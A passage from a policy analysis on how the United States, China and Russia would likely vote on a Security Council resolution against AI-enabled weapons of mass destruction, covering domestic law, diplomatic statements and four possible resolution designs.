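American law cannot protect Americans from a weapon made in a country with weak laws. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* makes this argument against Kratsios, noting that he did not explain how sovereignty would help against a pandemic caused by a new bioweapon made abroad with AI's help. American officials reasoned similarly when they wrote Resolution 1540 in 2004. The argument is good up to a point, but a misuse offence would add little to the duties in that resolution, and whether a weak state enforced it would depend on police and laboratories that the new resolution could not supply.

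On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has no inspectorate to check whether its members comply. Trump said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

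Little seems to have come of this proposal. The administration does not appear to have published a design or a timetable by October 2026, and Trump did not return to the idea in the long passage on AI that RedState quotes from his next speech to the Assembly. The convention's members had a working group on strengthening the treaty, with a deadline at the end of 2025, but it did not agree on a verification scheme. The proposal also had a different aim from an AI resolution. It would have used AI to catch governments that make weapons, and would not have let anyone inspect the companies that make AI. Still, it is evidence that Trump would not reject an international measure just because it mentioned AI and biology together.

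The White House had by then accepted the danger in a formal document. *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the administration's strategy for leading the world in the technology, warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens and proposed three measures:

- institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers;
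- those suppliers would share data, so that a customer whom one of them had refused could not simply go to the next;
- the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first two measures would work whether or not an AI model had helped the customer, because somebody who wants to build a virus from a published sequence usually needs to order genetic material. They would also put no duty on AI developers. An American draft could well ask every state to require DNA suppliers to screen orders, which would probably prevent more harm than a new criminal offence. Such a resolution would have little to do with AI, which might make it easier for the United States to accept.

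A more demanding resolution has commercial appeal for the United States. Leading American developers already say that they test their models for weapons-related capabilities and guard against misuse. If the Council obliged every state to require this of its developers, foreign competitors would bear the same costs, and American firms would be less likely to be undercut by rivals that skipped the tests.

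But compliance could easily be uneven between Chinese and American developers. If the duty were as loosely worded as those in Resolution 1540, China could report that its developers met the standard, and nobody at the UN would be able to contradict it. Meanwhile, journalists, shareholders and a hostile congressional committee might all ask an American developer whether it was obeying international law. An official who wanted to slow Chinese companies down would trust export controls more, because Washington can write and enforce them by itself.

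The companies also disagree among themselves. Amodei has asked for a narrow ban, while Altman has favoured a forum led by the United States. Anthropic's support may not help much with this White House. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of stoking fear to get regulations that suited it. A sponsor would do better with a public endorsement from several competitors, including some that the administration likes.

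### No Senate vote, but possibly an Act of Congress

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but a Security Council vote needs only the president's instruction, because the UN Participation Act of 1945 directs the American representative to vote as the president decides. Trump could therefore bind the United States under Article 25 of the UN Charter without Congress's approval, even if 34 senators, enough to defeat a treaty, objected.

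The vote would not change American law, however. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), a federal appeals court found that private citizens could not enforce a Council resolution on Namibia in American courts unless Congress passed a law to implement it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president cannot make an international obligation of this kind domestic law by his own order. If the Council required states to make AI developers test their models, the United States would owe that duty to other states, but American companies would not have to test their models until domestic law required it.

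The UN Participation Act gives the president some power to carry out the Council's non-military measures on his own. He can do so by regulating economic relations and communications between the United States and foreign countries or their nationals. Congress wrote the act with trade sanctions in mind. He could perhaps use it to stop a company from sending a model's weights abroad, but not to make a company in California test a model that it offers only to Americans.

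A president who used the Council to act before Congress did would also suffer politically. In July 2015 the Council endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran at the start of the period Congress had reserved to review it. Members of both parties complained that President Barack Obama had bypassed them. Trump's opponents, and members of his own party who distrust the UN, could make the same complaint about a resolution on AI.

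How much new law Congress would have to pass depends on what the resolution required. An obligation to criminalise misuse would probably require none, because federal statutes already punish anyone who develops or acquires a biological or chemical weapon, or who attempts or conspires to do so. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code also makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute instructions for making one, while intending the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knowing that a particular recipient plans to use it for one. Someone who adapted an AI model to guide a terrorist through making a nerve agent might well fall under that section, but a company whose model gave the same guidance to a stranger almost certainly would not, because it would have neither the intent nor the knowledge the section requires.

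Kratsios told the Council that the government had "clarified the existing law enforcement tools" for harmful uses of AI, according to MeriTalk. Trump announced an "AI Force" three days before his speech, and the Hindustan Times quotes him as placing it under the "existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". The administration thus prefers to use criminal law against the misuse of AI, and a misuse offence would mean asking other governments to do the same.

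A requirement that AI developers adopt safeguards would be much harder to put into effect. No federal statute appears to require developers to test models for weapons-related capabilities before release, and the Commerce Department's tests depend on agreements with the companies. Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help to someone making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers similar ground.

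Neither state has a regulator that licenses models. In California a developer largely sets its own standard, and the state can fine it for not publishing the standard or for breaking it. This might barely satisfy a loosely worded resolution if the rest of the country had the same law. But in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Kratsios has said that the administration wants a national framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers, families and communities, but he did not mention weapons. If Congress overrode the state laws with a framework like that, the United States would have even less law for carrying out a safeguards duty.

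The White House has so far preferred a voluntary promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

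Both supporters and opponents of a resolution could cite the accord. A sponsor could say that the six companies had already accepted the principle of outside checks, so a binding duty would add little to their burden and would also reach foreign developers that had signed nothing. An opponent could say that the companies signed because the accord was voluntary, and that the United States had dealt with the problem without the UN. The administration's behavior has been closer to the opponent's argument. The accord also concerns how a company governs itself, and an auditor could approve a company's controls without finding out whether its model helps people make weapons.

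### What Biden's government wanted

Part of this resistance is specific to the Trump administration, but the rest would outlast it. The Biden administration is the obvious comparison because it took the opposite view of AI safety and the UN.

When Antony Blinken chaired the Council's meeting on AI in December 2024, he told members that the misuse of AI threatened international peace and security. The United States had written the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024. That September, the United States joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, which committed states to creating the panel that the United States voted against in 2026. At home, President Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government.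 Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

But the Biden administration kept its international commitments voluntary. The General Assembly's resolution is not binding, and Blinken does not appear to have asked the Security Council for a binding text on AI, although the United States held the Council's presidency and could have circulated one. Biden's government was less hostile to the UN than Trump's is, but both have left decisions about American developers to Americans.

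The Biden administration was more willing to control the technology itself. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful AI models, except those whose weights were public. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Kratsios later complained that it had prevented AI exports and put partners such as India in "a supposed second tier". The two administrations disagreed about how tightly to restrict AI exports, but both treated the decision as Washington's to make.

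The longest-standing American objection is to inspection. In July 2001, the George W. Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that inspectors would miss violations while exposing defence work and trade secrets. The Obama administration declined to revive the protocol in 2009. The Biden administration agreed to discuss verification again but did not commit the country to accepting it. The American objections apply at least as well to AI laboratories, because an inspector might copy their most valuable property, the files containing their model weights.

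A later president might stop talking about hoaxes and globalists, and would probably find it easier to vote for a resolution with "AI" in the title. But any president is much less likely to let the Council decide what an American company may release or who may enter its laboratories. Every administration since 2001 has wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, which is why the United States asked for Resolution 1540.

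### How the United States would probably vote

The United States would probably not veto a **misuse offence**. It would vote yes if its officials had written or heavily shaped the text, and would be more likely to abstain if another government had put the text forward without involving them. The offence would fit the administration's reliance on criminal law, require little or nothing of Congress, and leave American companies alone. If Trump vetoed it, he would have to explain why he had blocked a measure against terrorists with biological weapons a year after promising to lead the world against such weapons.

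However, Kratsios has told governments not to join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". A misuse offence is close to purely symbolic, since Resolution 1540 and American law already cover nearly all of it. Washington could conclude that the text would only establish that the Council may legislate on AI, and veto it to prevent that precedent. A veto is a serious possibility, but it seems less likely than an abstention, which would let the United States record the same objection without having to defend a veto. It could still veto any later resolution.

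The United States would probably veto a **developer safeguards duty** unless the sponsor weakened "decides" to "calls upon". The duty would create an obligation on American companies that originated with the Council, and Trump would need Congress to pass a law it has not passed so far. The administration's recent shift is the best reason to doubt this forecast. It signed the accord within a week of Kratsios's second statement to the Council. IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026) reports that by 8 October Secretary of State Marco Rubio was announcing a high-level task force and conceding that AI posed serious risks that governments must address. If the White House came to want enforceable rules at home, it might soon want the same rules for everybody else. So far, though, it has kept control of every decision. It could also spread such rules by making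 them a condition of access to American technology, without accepting any duty itself.

**Release control** would almost certainly draw an American veto under Trump. He has already withdrawn a milder American version, his officials promote American open models abroad, and a duty to restrict transfers could limit what the United States shares with its allies. American courts have also treated computer source code as a form of speech, so a company that needed a licence to publish its weights could sue under the First Amendment. Yet a worldwide control on publishing weights might hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, because the most capable American models are mostly closed, and that could tempt an administration that describes AI as a race. But Beijing would see this too and would be very unlikely to let the text pass, so Washington would have offended its own open-source developers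 without gaining anything.

**International inspection** would draw a veto from the current administration and from any likely successor, and this is the safest of the four predictions. The United States has let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants since it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but the Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent, and Congress then gave the president the power to refuse an inspection that he thought might threaten national security. Senators could not attach conditions to a Council resolution, because it would not go to the Senate. The American delegation could write a national-security exemption into the draft, but the other permanent members would then want one for their own laboratories, and most of the places worth inspecting would be exempt.

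## China: support for UN rules and suspicion of controls

Chinese diplomats often tell the Security Council that the United Nations should lead in governing AI. In the same speeches, they accuse other countries of using security as a pretext for withholding technology. A resolution against AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction would give them UN rules, but it could also give the United States a new legal reason to refuse China chips or software. China's vote would depend largely on whether it saw the draft as a step toward UN governance or as a justification for export controls.

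### What China has said since 2023

At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse". He supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting guiding principles, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*. He also said that leading technology companies should make clear who is responsible for their systems and avoid developing technology that could do serious harm, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang offered this as advice rather than as a developer safeguards duty that states would have to enforce.

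The British foreign secretary told the same meeting that AI could help states and non-State actors seek weapons of mass destruction. The UN's summary of Zhang's speech does not mention such weapons. The South China Morning Post quotes him accusing "a certain developed country" of forming exclusive clubs to obstruct other countries' technology. He plainly meant the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China nine months earlier.

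President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023. One principle is that countries should work together to stop terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups from misusing AI. Chinese officials have repeated this almost word for word since. The initiative also opposes technological barriers and supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework.

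In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, three days after the White House published its own action plan. The Chinese plan covers technical standards, risk assessment, open-source software and help for developing countries. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. By September 2026 the organisation existed, and Fu Cong, Zhang's successor as ambassador, told the Council that it was the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, Xinhua reported. The organisation gives China a forum in which the United States has no veto.

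| Statement | Misuse by non-State actors | Kind of rules | Where to make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, July 2023 | Absent from the UN's summary | Guiding principles | The UN, in a coordinating role |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals | Norms and standards based on consensus | The UN framework |
| Action plan, July 2025 | General language about safety risks | Voluntary standards and risk assessment | The UN as the main channel |
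| Ma Zhaoxu, September 2025 | Terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals | Norms and standards based on consensus | The UN, with an "indispensable" role for the Council |
| Fu Cong, September 2026 | Terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals | A framework with broad consensus | The UN as the main channel |

China does not appear to single out weapons of mass destruction or ask for binding law in any of these statements. Fu would know the subject well, because he used to run the foreign ministry's arms control department.

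Ma, the executive vice foreign minister, came closest to inviting the Council to act. In the United Nations transcript of the September 2025 debate, he asks it to give "due regard" to the misuse of AI by terrorists and to promote a joint international response. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) leaves out that request and describes the Council as "duty-bound to assist" in governing AI. The English wording is only weak evidence, since a machine transcribed an interpreter's words. But the omission suggests that terrorist misuse was not the part the ministry most wanted readers to notice.

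The day after the Council's debate, at the launch of the General Assembly's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Ma called for equal participation and equal decision-making by all countries (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025) describes the resolution that created the Dialogue and the scientific panel as a significant step forward. The Council cannot offer equal decision-making, so if a draft on AI displeased Beijing, Chinese diplomats could quote Ma and argue that the subject belonged in the Assembly.

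In his September 2026 speech, Fu took a harder line on terrorists and on Washington. He told the Council that countries must combat the abuse of AI by terrorist groups, extremists and transnational criminals, and called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also attacked powers that sought "digital hegemony" through a technological monopoly, according to dpa-AFX, and said technology giants should submit to regulation by law. At Latvia's debate two months later, he asked governments to protect every country's right to use technology peacefully and not to stretch the idea of national security too far, the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News reported.

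China has been more specific about terrorism in the Council's counter-terrorism meetings. In August 2026 its chargé d'affaires, Sun Lei, said that terrorists were using AI, drones and the internet for incitement, recruitment, financing and attacks, according to Xinhua's *China calls for effective governance of emerging technologies to fight terrorism* (2026). He wanted better risk assessment and regulation to keep such technology from the "three forces", the Chinese government's term for terrorism, ethnic separatism and religious extremism. A resolution's sponsor could cite his warning about terrorists' use of AI as evidence of Chinese support, but his reference to the "three forces" would worry Western governments, which accuse China of treating peaceful dissent in Xinjiang as terrorism. A draft confined to weapons of mass destruction would raise this concern much less than a general ban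 on terrorists' use of AI.

### The controls China already accepts

China voted for Resolution 1540 and so accepted a binding duty to control exports of weapons-related materials. The same year, it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lists meeting non-proliferation obligations among its purposes. The law covers technology and services as well as goods. Exporters must apply for a licence even for items that are not on a control list if they know, or should know, that a buyer might use them for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism.

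A Chinese official could therefore argue that the law already applies to a company selling a specialised biology model to a suspicious foreign laboratory. It is much less clear how the law would apply to a company that posted the model online for anybody to download, because there would be no particular buyer to suspect.

China has controlled some AI exports for other reasons. In August 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok, China added technology for personalised recommendations and AI interfaces to its list of restricted exports. Chinese companies now need a licence to transfer that technology abroad. China has also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, partly to gain leverage over American trade policy. It objects strongly when other countries use export controls against it, but it does not object to such controls in principle.

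The government has promoted voluntary rules for biology too. In 2021 Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. These set out ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. For example, scientists should consider how others might misuse their research and tell people about the risks. China presented the guidelines to members of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention's 2022 review conference did not formally endorse them. Still, they show that Chinese and American institutions can agree on what responsible biologists should do, and a resolution could encourage states to use them with little risk of a dispute.

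China's support for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention is weak evidence that it would accept inspections. After the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, China kept calling for talks on a binding one, and it repeated the call in a joint statement with Russia in October 2021. This position committed China to little while the United States refused. But China has accepted nuclear and chemical inspections. In 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring into force an additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives the agency more information and some extra access. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly visit its chemical plants.

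In those cases China had negotiated the rules beforehand and was not under suspicion. But in July 2021, when the World Health Organization proposed to audit laboratories in the area where the first human cases of Covid-19 had appeared, a Chinese vice health minister rejected the plan, saying it disrespected common sense. A request to enter a Chinese AI laboratory after a suspected attack would resemble that proposal much more than it would a routine visit to a chemical plant.

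### The complaint about "peaceful uses"

China's 2021 General Assembly resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology is the best guide to what it would resist. The resolution expresses concern about undue restrictions on exporting materials, equipment and technology to developing countries for peaceful purposes, and urges states to remove any restrictions that are incompatible with their treaty obligations. The Assembly adopted it that December. Russia voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France were among the more than fifty states that voted against. China introduced a follow-up the next year, and the Western countries again opposed it.

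China was aiming mainly at bodies such as the Australia Group, in which some forty governments coordinate their export controls on items that could help make chemical or biological weapons. China is not a member. It argues that a small group of countries writes the control lists while the countries they affect have no say. Western governments reply that the controls stop proliferation, that most licence applications succeed, and that the resolution would weaken a system that works. China's argument has some force, because a country that the group's members refuse to supply has nowhere to appeal. The resolution also leaves states' non-proliferation obligations intact, so it does not endorse unrestricted sales.

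China makes the same complaint in nearly everything it says about AI. In December 2024 Fu told the Council that AI was not "a cake for a small group of people" and that China firmly opposed discriminatory barriers, according to *China’s envoy*, a China Daily report (Zhang, 2024). China has made the point even at the OPCW, where the danger of AI-designed chemical weapons would be an obvious subject. In October 2025 its delegation there opposed letting a few countries monopolise the development and governance of AI (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*). The delegation also described a workshop that China and the OPCW had held in Shanghai that June, where 39 people from 28 countries learned how to apply AI to chemistry.

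Spreading AI skills in chemistry conflicts somewhat with keeping them from people who want to make nerve agents, though no more than teaching any chemistry course does. China's diplomats tend to favour access. They would probably ask for a resolution to promise training and technology as well as restrictions, just as Sun called for technology transfer to help developing countries fight terrorism. The United States could accept a vague sentence about assistance, but not one that criticised its chip controls.

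China would have more say over a Council resolution than over the controls it complains about. It has no vote on American export rules or the Australia Group's lists, but it could veto a Council text or demand changes, as it did over interdiction in 2004. If Beijing only wanted a say in the rules, it should prefer the Council. But a new resolution would not replace the American controls. Washington could keep refusing to sell advanced chips and cite the resolution's duty to prevent misuse as an extra justification, and China would have no control over how the United States applied a rule it had helped to write.

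### What the rules at home require

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but mostly for purposes other than preventing weapons of mass destruction. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, forbid services to generate content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or extremism, or is objectionable to the Communist Party in many other ways. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not cover organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. They mainly control what Chinese users can read, and a model could pass a review of its political content while still containing extensive information about toxins.

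The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with weapons directly. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published the first version in September 2024. It told developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training material. Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025, nine days before Ma addressed the Council. It explains in more detail that models absorb basic theory about these weapons during training and can combine it with documents they retrieve while answering a question. It warns that without effective control, extremists and terrorists could become able to design, make and use such weapons, which would undermine existing controls and threaten peace and security.

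This passage is close to the case a sponsor would make for an AI version of Resolution 1540. It refers to the same weapons and the same kind of user, and it describes the risk as a threat to international peace. A sponsor could show the passage to the Chinese delegation and ask whether it still represents Beijing's view.

However, the framework is guidance, and companies that ignore it face no penalties. Filtering training data is also only a partial safeguard, because useful facts about pathogens and poisons appear throughout ordinary biology and chemistry. The framework shows that Chinese regulators recognise the risk, but it does not show how many Chinese companies test their models for it or what the government would do with a model that failed.

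Chinese criminal law already covers most of what a misuse offence would require. A 2015 amendment made it a crime to prepare for terrorism by obtaining weapons, planning an attack or making "other preparations", which could easily include asking an AI model for instructions. The Biosecurity Law of 2021 forbids anyone to develop, make or acquire biological weapons. China might have to clarify how these laws apply to somebody who adapted a model for a terrorist, but its legislature would not resist.

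### Positioning or a real fear of terrorists?

China's enthusiasm for the UN can be read as an easy way of embarrassing Washington. The United States rejects global governance of AI, so whenever China speaks in favour of it, developing countries see the contrast. China also has commercial reasons for wanting those countries to choose Chinese technology, and Fu told the Council that each country had a right to choose for itself.

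China's conduct outside the speeches gives this reading some support. In November 2023 it joined the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement from Britain's AI safety summit that mentioned risks in biotechnology. The ministerial statement from the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 named the danger of AI helping non-State actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed it, but China, which attended the talks, did not. China may have objected to some other part of the text, or to a process that American allies led, but it did not take an easy opportunity to endorse the concern in language much like that of Resolution 1540.

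China has also held the Council presidency more than once since July 2023 and could have raised the matter then, but other members convened all five formal meetings on AI. Its leaders have focused on the Shanghai conference, where Xi gave the keynote address in July 2026, according to Fudan University (2026). If China badly wanted binding rules against AI-enabled terrorism, it would probably have drafted some.

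The other reading is that China really does fear terrorists and criminals with such weapons. The safety framework is the best evidence, because it contains instructions for Chinese developers and gains China little in an argument with Washington. The committee also published it in English, so it had foreign readers in mind, but the advice on training data would be odd to invent for show. China has other reasons to worry. Its cities are large and crowded, and its government treats even small terrorist groups as a threat to the state. It has also seen weapons knowledge escape before. The bomb designs that Libya handed over in 2004, which came from the Khan network, reportedly included text in Chinese.

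China seems to want terrorists kept away from such weapons, but it cares more about its own access to technology and its reputation among developing countries. These priorities would explain why it has supported the aim in general terms for three years without proposing a resolution. They also suggest that China would accept a narrow resolution proposed by another country, provided it did not cover chips, exports or the openness of models.

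Relations with Washington could change this calculation. Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, the day after the Council's meeting, and called for stronger communication and for AI to remain under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). If the two governments agreed on a short text, the Council could adopt it fairly quickly. They might equally decide they could manage the most serious risks between themselves, without giving the Council's other thirteen members a chance to amend the terms.

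### When China would vote yes, abstain or veto

China rarely vetoes alone. As far as the public record shows, it last did so in February 1999, when it ended a UN peacekeeping force in Macedonia shortly after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. Since then it has either vetoed together with Russia or abstained and let Russia veto alone, as it did in the 2024 vote on weapons in space. If China mildly objected to a draft on AI, it would therefore be more likely to abstain than to veto, unless Russia or the United States was also going to block it.

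China would probably vote for a misuse offence. It would match what Chinese diplomats have said since 2023 about terrorists and criminals, and would require almost no new Chinese law. Beijing would ask for a clause protecting peaceful uses, and it has already accepted such wording in the preamble of Resolution 1540. It would abstain if the sponsor refused such a clause or if the draft implied that countries should withhold technology from one another. China could veto a text that accused a Chinese company of helping terrorists, but that text would no longer be the narrow measure the sponsor intended.

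China's vote on a developer safeguards duty is the hardest of the four to predict. Chinese regulators already order companies to assess their services, so China could comply more easily than the United States, where Congress would have to act. Fu's remark that technology giants should submit to regulation by law also suggests support. If each state could choose its own tests and the resolution offered help to poorer countries, China would most likely abstain, but it might vote yes. China would probably veto a resolution that adopted standards written by American companies or by a forum led by the United States, because foreign governments could then cite a failed test to exclude Chinese models from their markets.

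If Chinese diplomats knew that the United States would veto a draft on safeguards, they could vote for it without accepting any obligation and blame Washington for its failure. A yes vote would then be weaker evidence of China's support, and a sponsor should give more weight to the changes China asked for in private.

China would probably veto release control. Fu asked the Council in September 2026 to encourage open-source AI, Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and Beijing would see a duty to restrict transfers as similar to the controls it has condemned in the General Assembly. China might abstain if each government could decide which models were too dangerous to publish. It could accept that because it already licenses some exports of AI technology, but it could then approve every Chinese release, and the resolution would achieve little.

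China would veto international inspection if the sponsor forced a vote. Inspections would send foreigners into laboratories owned by some of China's most valuable companies, to examine technology that its government considers vital to national security. China could veto the draft and still support verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, by arguing that states should negotiate inspections in a treaty rather than have the Council impose them. The United States would almost certainly veto the same draft, so China would not have to stand alone.

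## Russia: objections to AI on the Council's agenda

Russian diplomats have told the Security Council that it should leave AI governance to other UN bodies, whereas Chinese diplomats see a role for the Council. Since December 2024, Russia has made this argument about AI and non-proliferation in particular. Taken literally, this position would rule out any AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, even one that imposed only light duties. But Russia has also spent years promoting a treaty against chemical and biological terrorism, and in 2022 it co-sponsored the renewal of the 1540 Committee.

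### The Council as the wrong forum

At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia disputed that there was anything to discuss. *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy* calls attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat far-fetched". Polyanskiy wanted experts to establish first what the risks were, which he said might take more than a year. He also read out a chatbot's answer to the question and claimed that the AI agreed with him, although it had listed possible dangers from cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. The list did not include weapons of mass destruction.

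By December 2024 Russia was arguing more about who should deal with AI than about whether it was dangerous. At a Security Council meeting that month, Antony Blinken, who chaired it, wanted the Council to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". According to the official record, the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, disagreed. He said that AI was a global issue and that the UN's plans for dealing with it, agreed at a summit that September, gave the Council no role. He called discussing AI's effect on non-proliferation in a new forum "premature to say the least".

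Polyanskiy repeated this almost word for word in September 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, he could not see how such a general topic fitted the Council's mandate, and he complained of "a clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" that might use the Council to protect their technological lead. But he also warned that a race between geopolitical rivals to build a technology nobody fully controlled could endanger humanity's existence, like the arms race. Such a danger would seem to fall well within the Council's mandate for international peace and security. His two positions are consistent only if Russia's real objection is to who would make the decisions.

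The complaint about membership has some basis. The UN's Western group, counting the United States, has about 15% of the UN's members and five of the Council's fifteen seats. But Russia can veto any substantive resolution those five support.

The bodies Russia prefers give it similar protection. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, praised a UN working group on information security as the "central global platform" on its subject. That group worked by consensus, as does the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, to which Russia wants to leave military AI. Russia can therefore block an agreement in such bodies without the embarrassment of casting a veto and facing the General Assembly debate that follows.

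Russia sounded milder in late 2026. At France's meeting in September, Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be consensual, inclusive and between governments, Xinhua reported. In November, at Latvia's debate on technology and conflict, Nebenzia said that the UN Charter and existing international law were as relevant as ever, and that no AI could replace people in building trust between warring parties. The account by TASS, the Russian state news agency, includes no complaint about the Council as the forum. But conflict resolution is plainly the Council's business, so he had less reason to complain, and neither report is evidence that Russia has dropped its objection.

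### No new limits on military AI

Russia's second objection concerns its own armed forces. TASS reported that in October 2026 Nebenzia told a Council debate on technology and maritime security that international law already applied in full to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing grounds for more restrictions or bans.

Oleg Postnikov, who heads the foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, explained the reasoning at more length in an interview with Interfax the same month. He said that governments must study how existing law applies and agree on terms, including a definition of "artificial intelligence", before they can discuss new rules. He added that most of the states demanding an immediate ban on autonomous weapons had no serious work of their own in the field.

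Postnikov was pleased with the Geneva group, which had adopted a report by consensus in early September. He said that it fully reflected Russia's priorities. According to a Washington Post account relayed by Mixnews, American and Russian diplomats spent 15 hours on the last day reworking the text behind closed doors, so quickly that other delegations could not keep up. They removed passages on reliability, predictability and ethics, and one that would have had a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike. The two governments, which accuse each other of bad faith in the Council, were able to work together in detail, but only to remove rules.

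A resolution limited to non-State actors would not restrict armies, so this objection gives Russia no reason to veto one. The objection also makes Russia less likely to obstruct a draft by trying to widen it, as it did with the 2024 draft on weapons in space. If Russia tried to extend the draft to military AI, it would be proposing limits that it opposes.

A sponsor could even quote Nebenzia's October speech, in which he said that scientific advances threaten international peace only in the wrong hands. He was defending military AI, but Resolution 1540 depends on much the same idea, since it concerns who may have dangerous weapons and materials.

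### Western rules and Russia's own resolution

Russia complains most often that Western governments and companies are writing rules for everyone else. In December 2024 Nebenzia accused the United States of imposing rules on others while exempting itself. He pointed out that the US government had just blacklisted four more Russian technology firms, including NtechLab, a facial-recognition company whose team had beaten Google's in a competition at the University of Washington. He asked the Council's members how they liked "that type of fair and inclusive environment". He did not mention that the European Union had sanctioned NtechLab the year before because Moscow's police used its software to find protesters.

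Polyanskiy has also objected to the process. In 2025 he criticised the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, which most developing countries did not attend, and asked who would decide which uses of AI were responsible. In 2023 he rejected supranational oversight bodies and any rules that applied beyond a state's own borders. He approved of company rules that were voluntary and subject to national law, like the code of ethics that Russian technology firms drew up. His position leaves room for a duty that each government carries out in its own way, but hardly any for common standards based on what American developers already do.

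In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The 13-paragraph draft expressly excludes military uses, according to CNews, a Russian technology outlet. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), it calls for developing countries to have wider access to AI and opposes the monopolisation of the technology by a few states and companies. It also says that human rights deserve protection at every stage of an AI system's life.

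Both outlets relied on Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, who said that Western states had voted against the draft and objected above all to its passages on sharing technology and development assistance. Neither outlet published the votes country by country. The United States, Britain and France were presumably among the 57. China probably voted in favour, since it makes the same complaint about monopolies, but this is a guess. The full Assembly, which usually confirms what its committees approve, was due to consider the draft in December. The resolution would not be binding even if adopted.

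The victory was modest, because more countries voted against or abstained than voted in favour. In 2024, the Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity without a vote, and Russia says it helped draft that text. The change of government in Washington since then must explain some of the difference, and the Russian draft may have been more pointed. But other governments also seem warier of such language when Russia proposes it.

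The vote suggests that if a binding draft reached the Council, Russia might ask for an amendment promising access to technology and condemning restrictions on it. Russia could defend this much more easily than an amendment on military AI. It would appeal to China and to elected members from developing countries, but the United States could not accept it while restricting chip sales to Russia and China.

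### What Russia has to gain or lose

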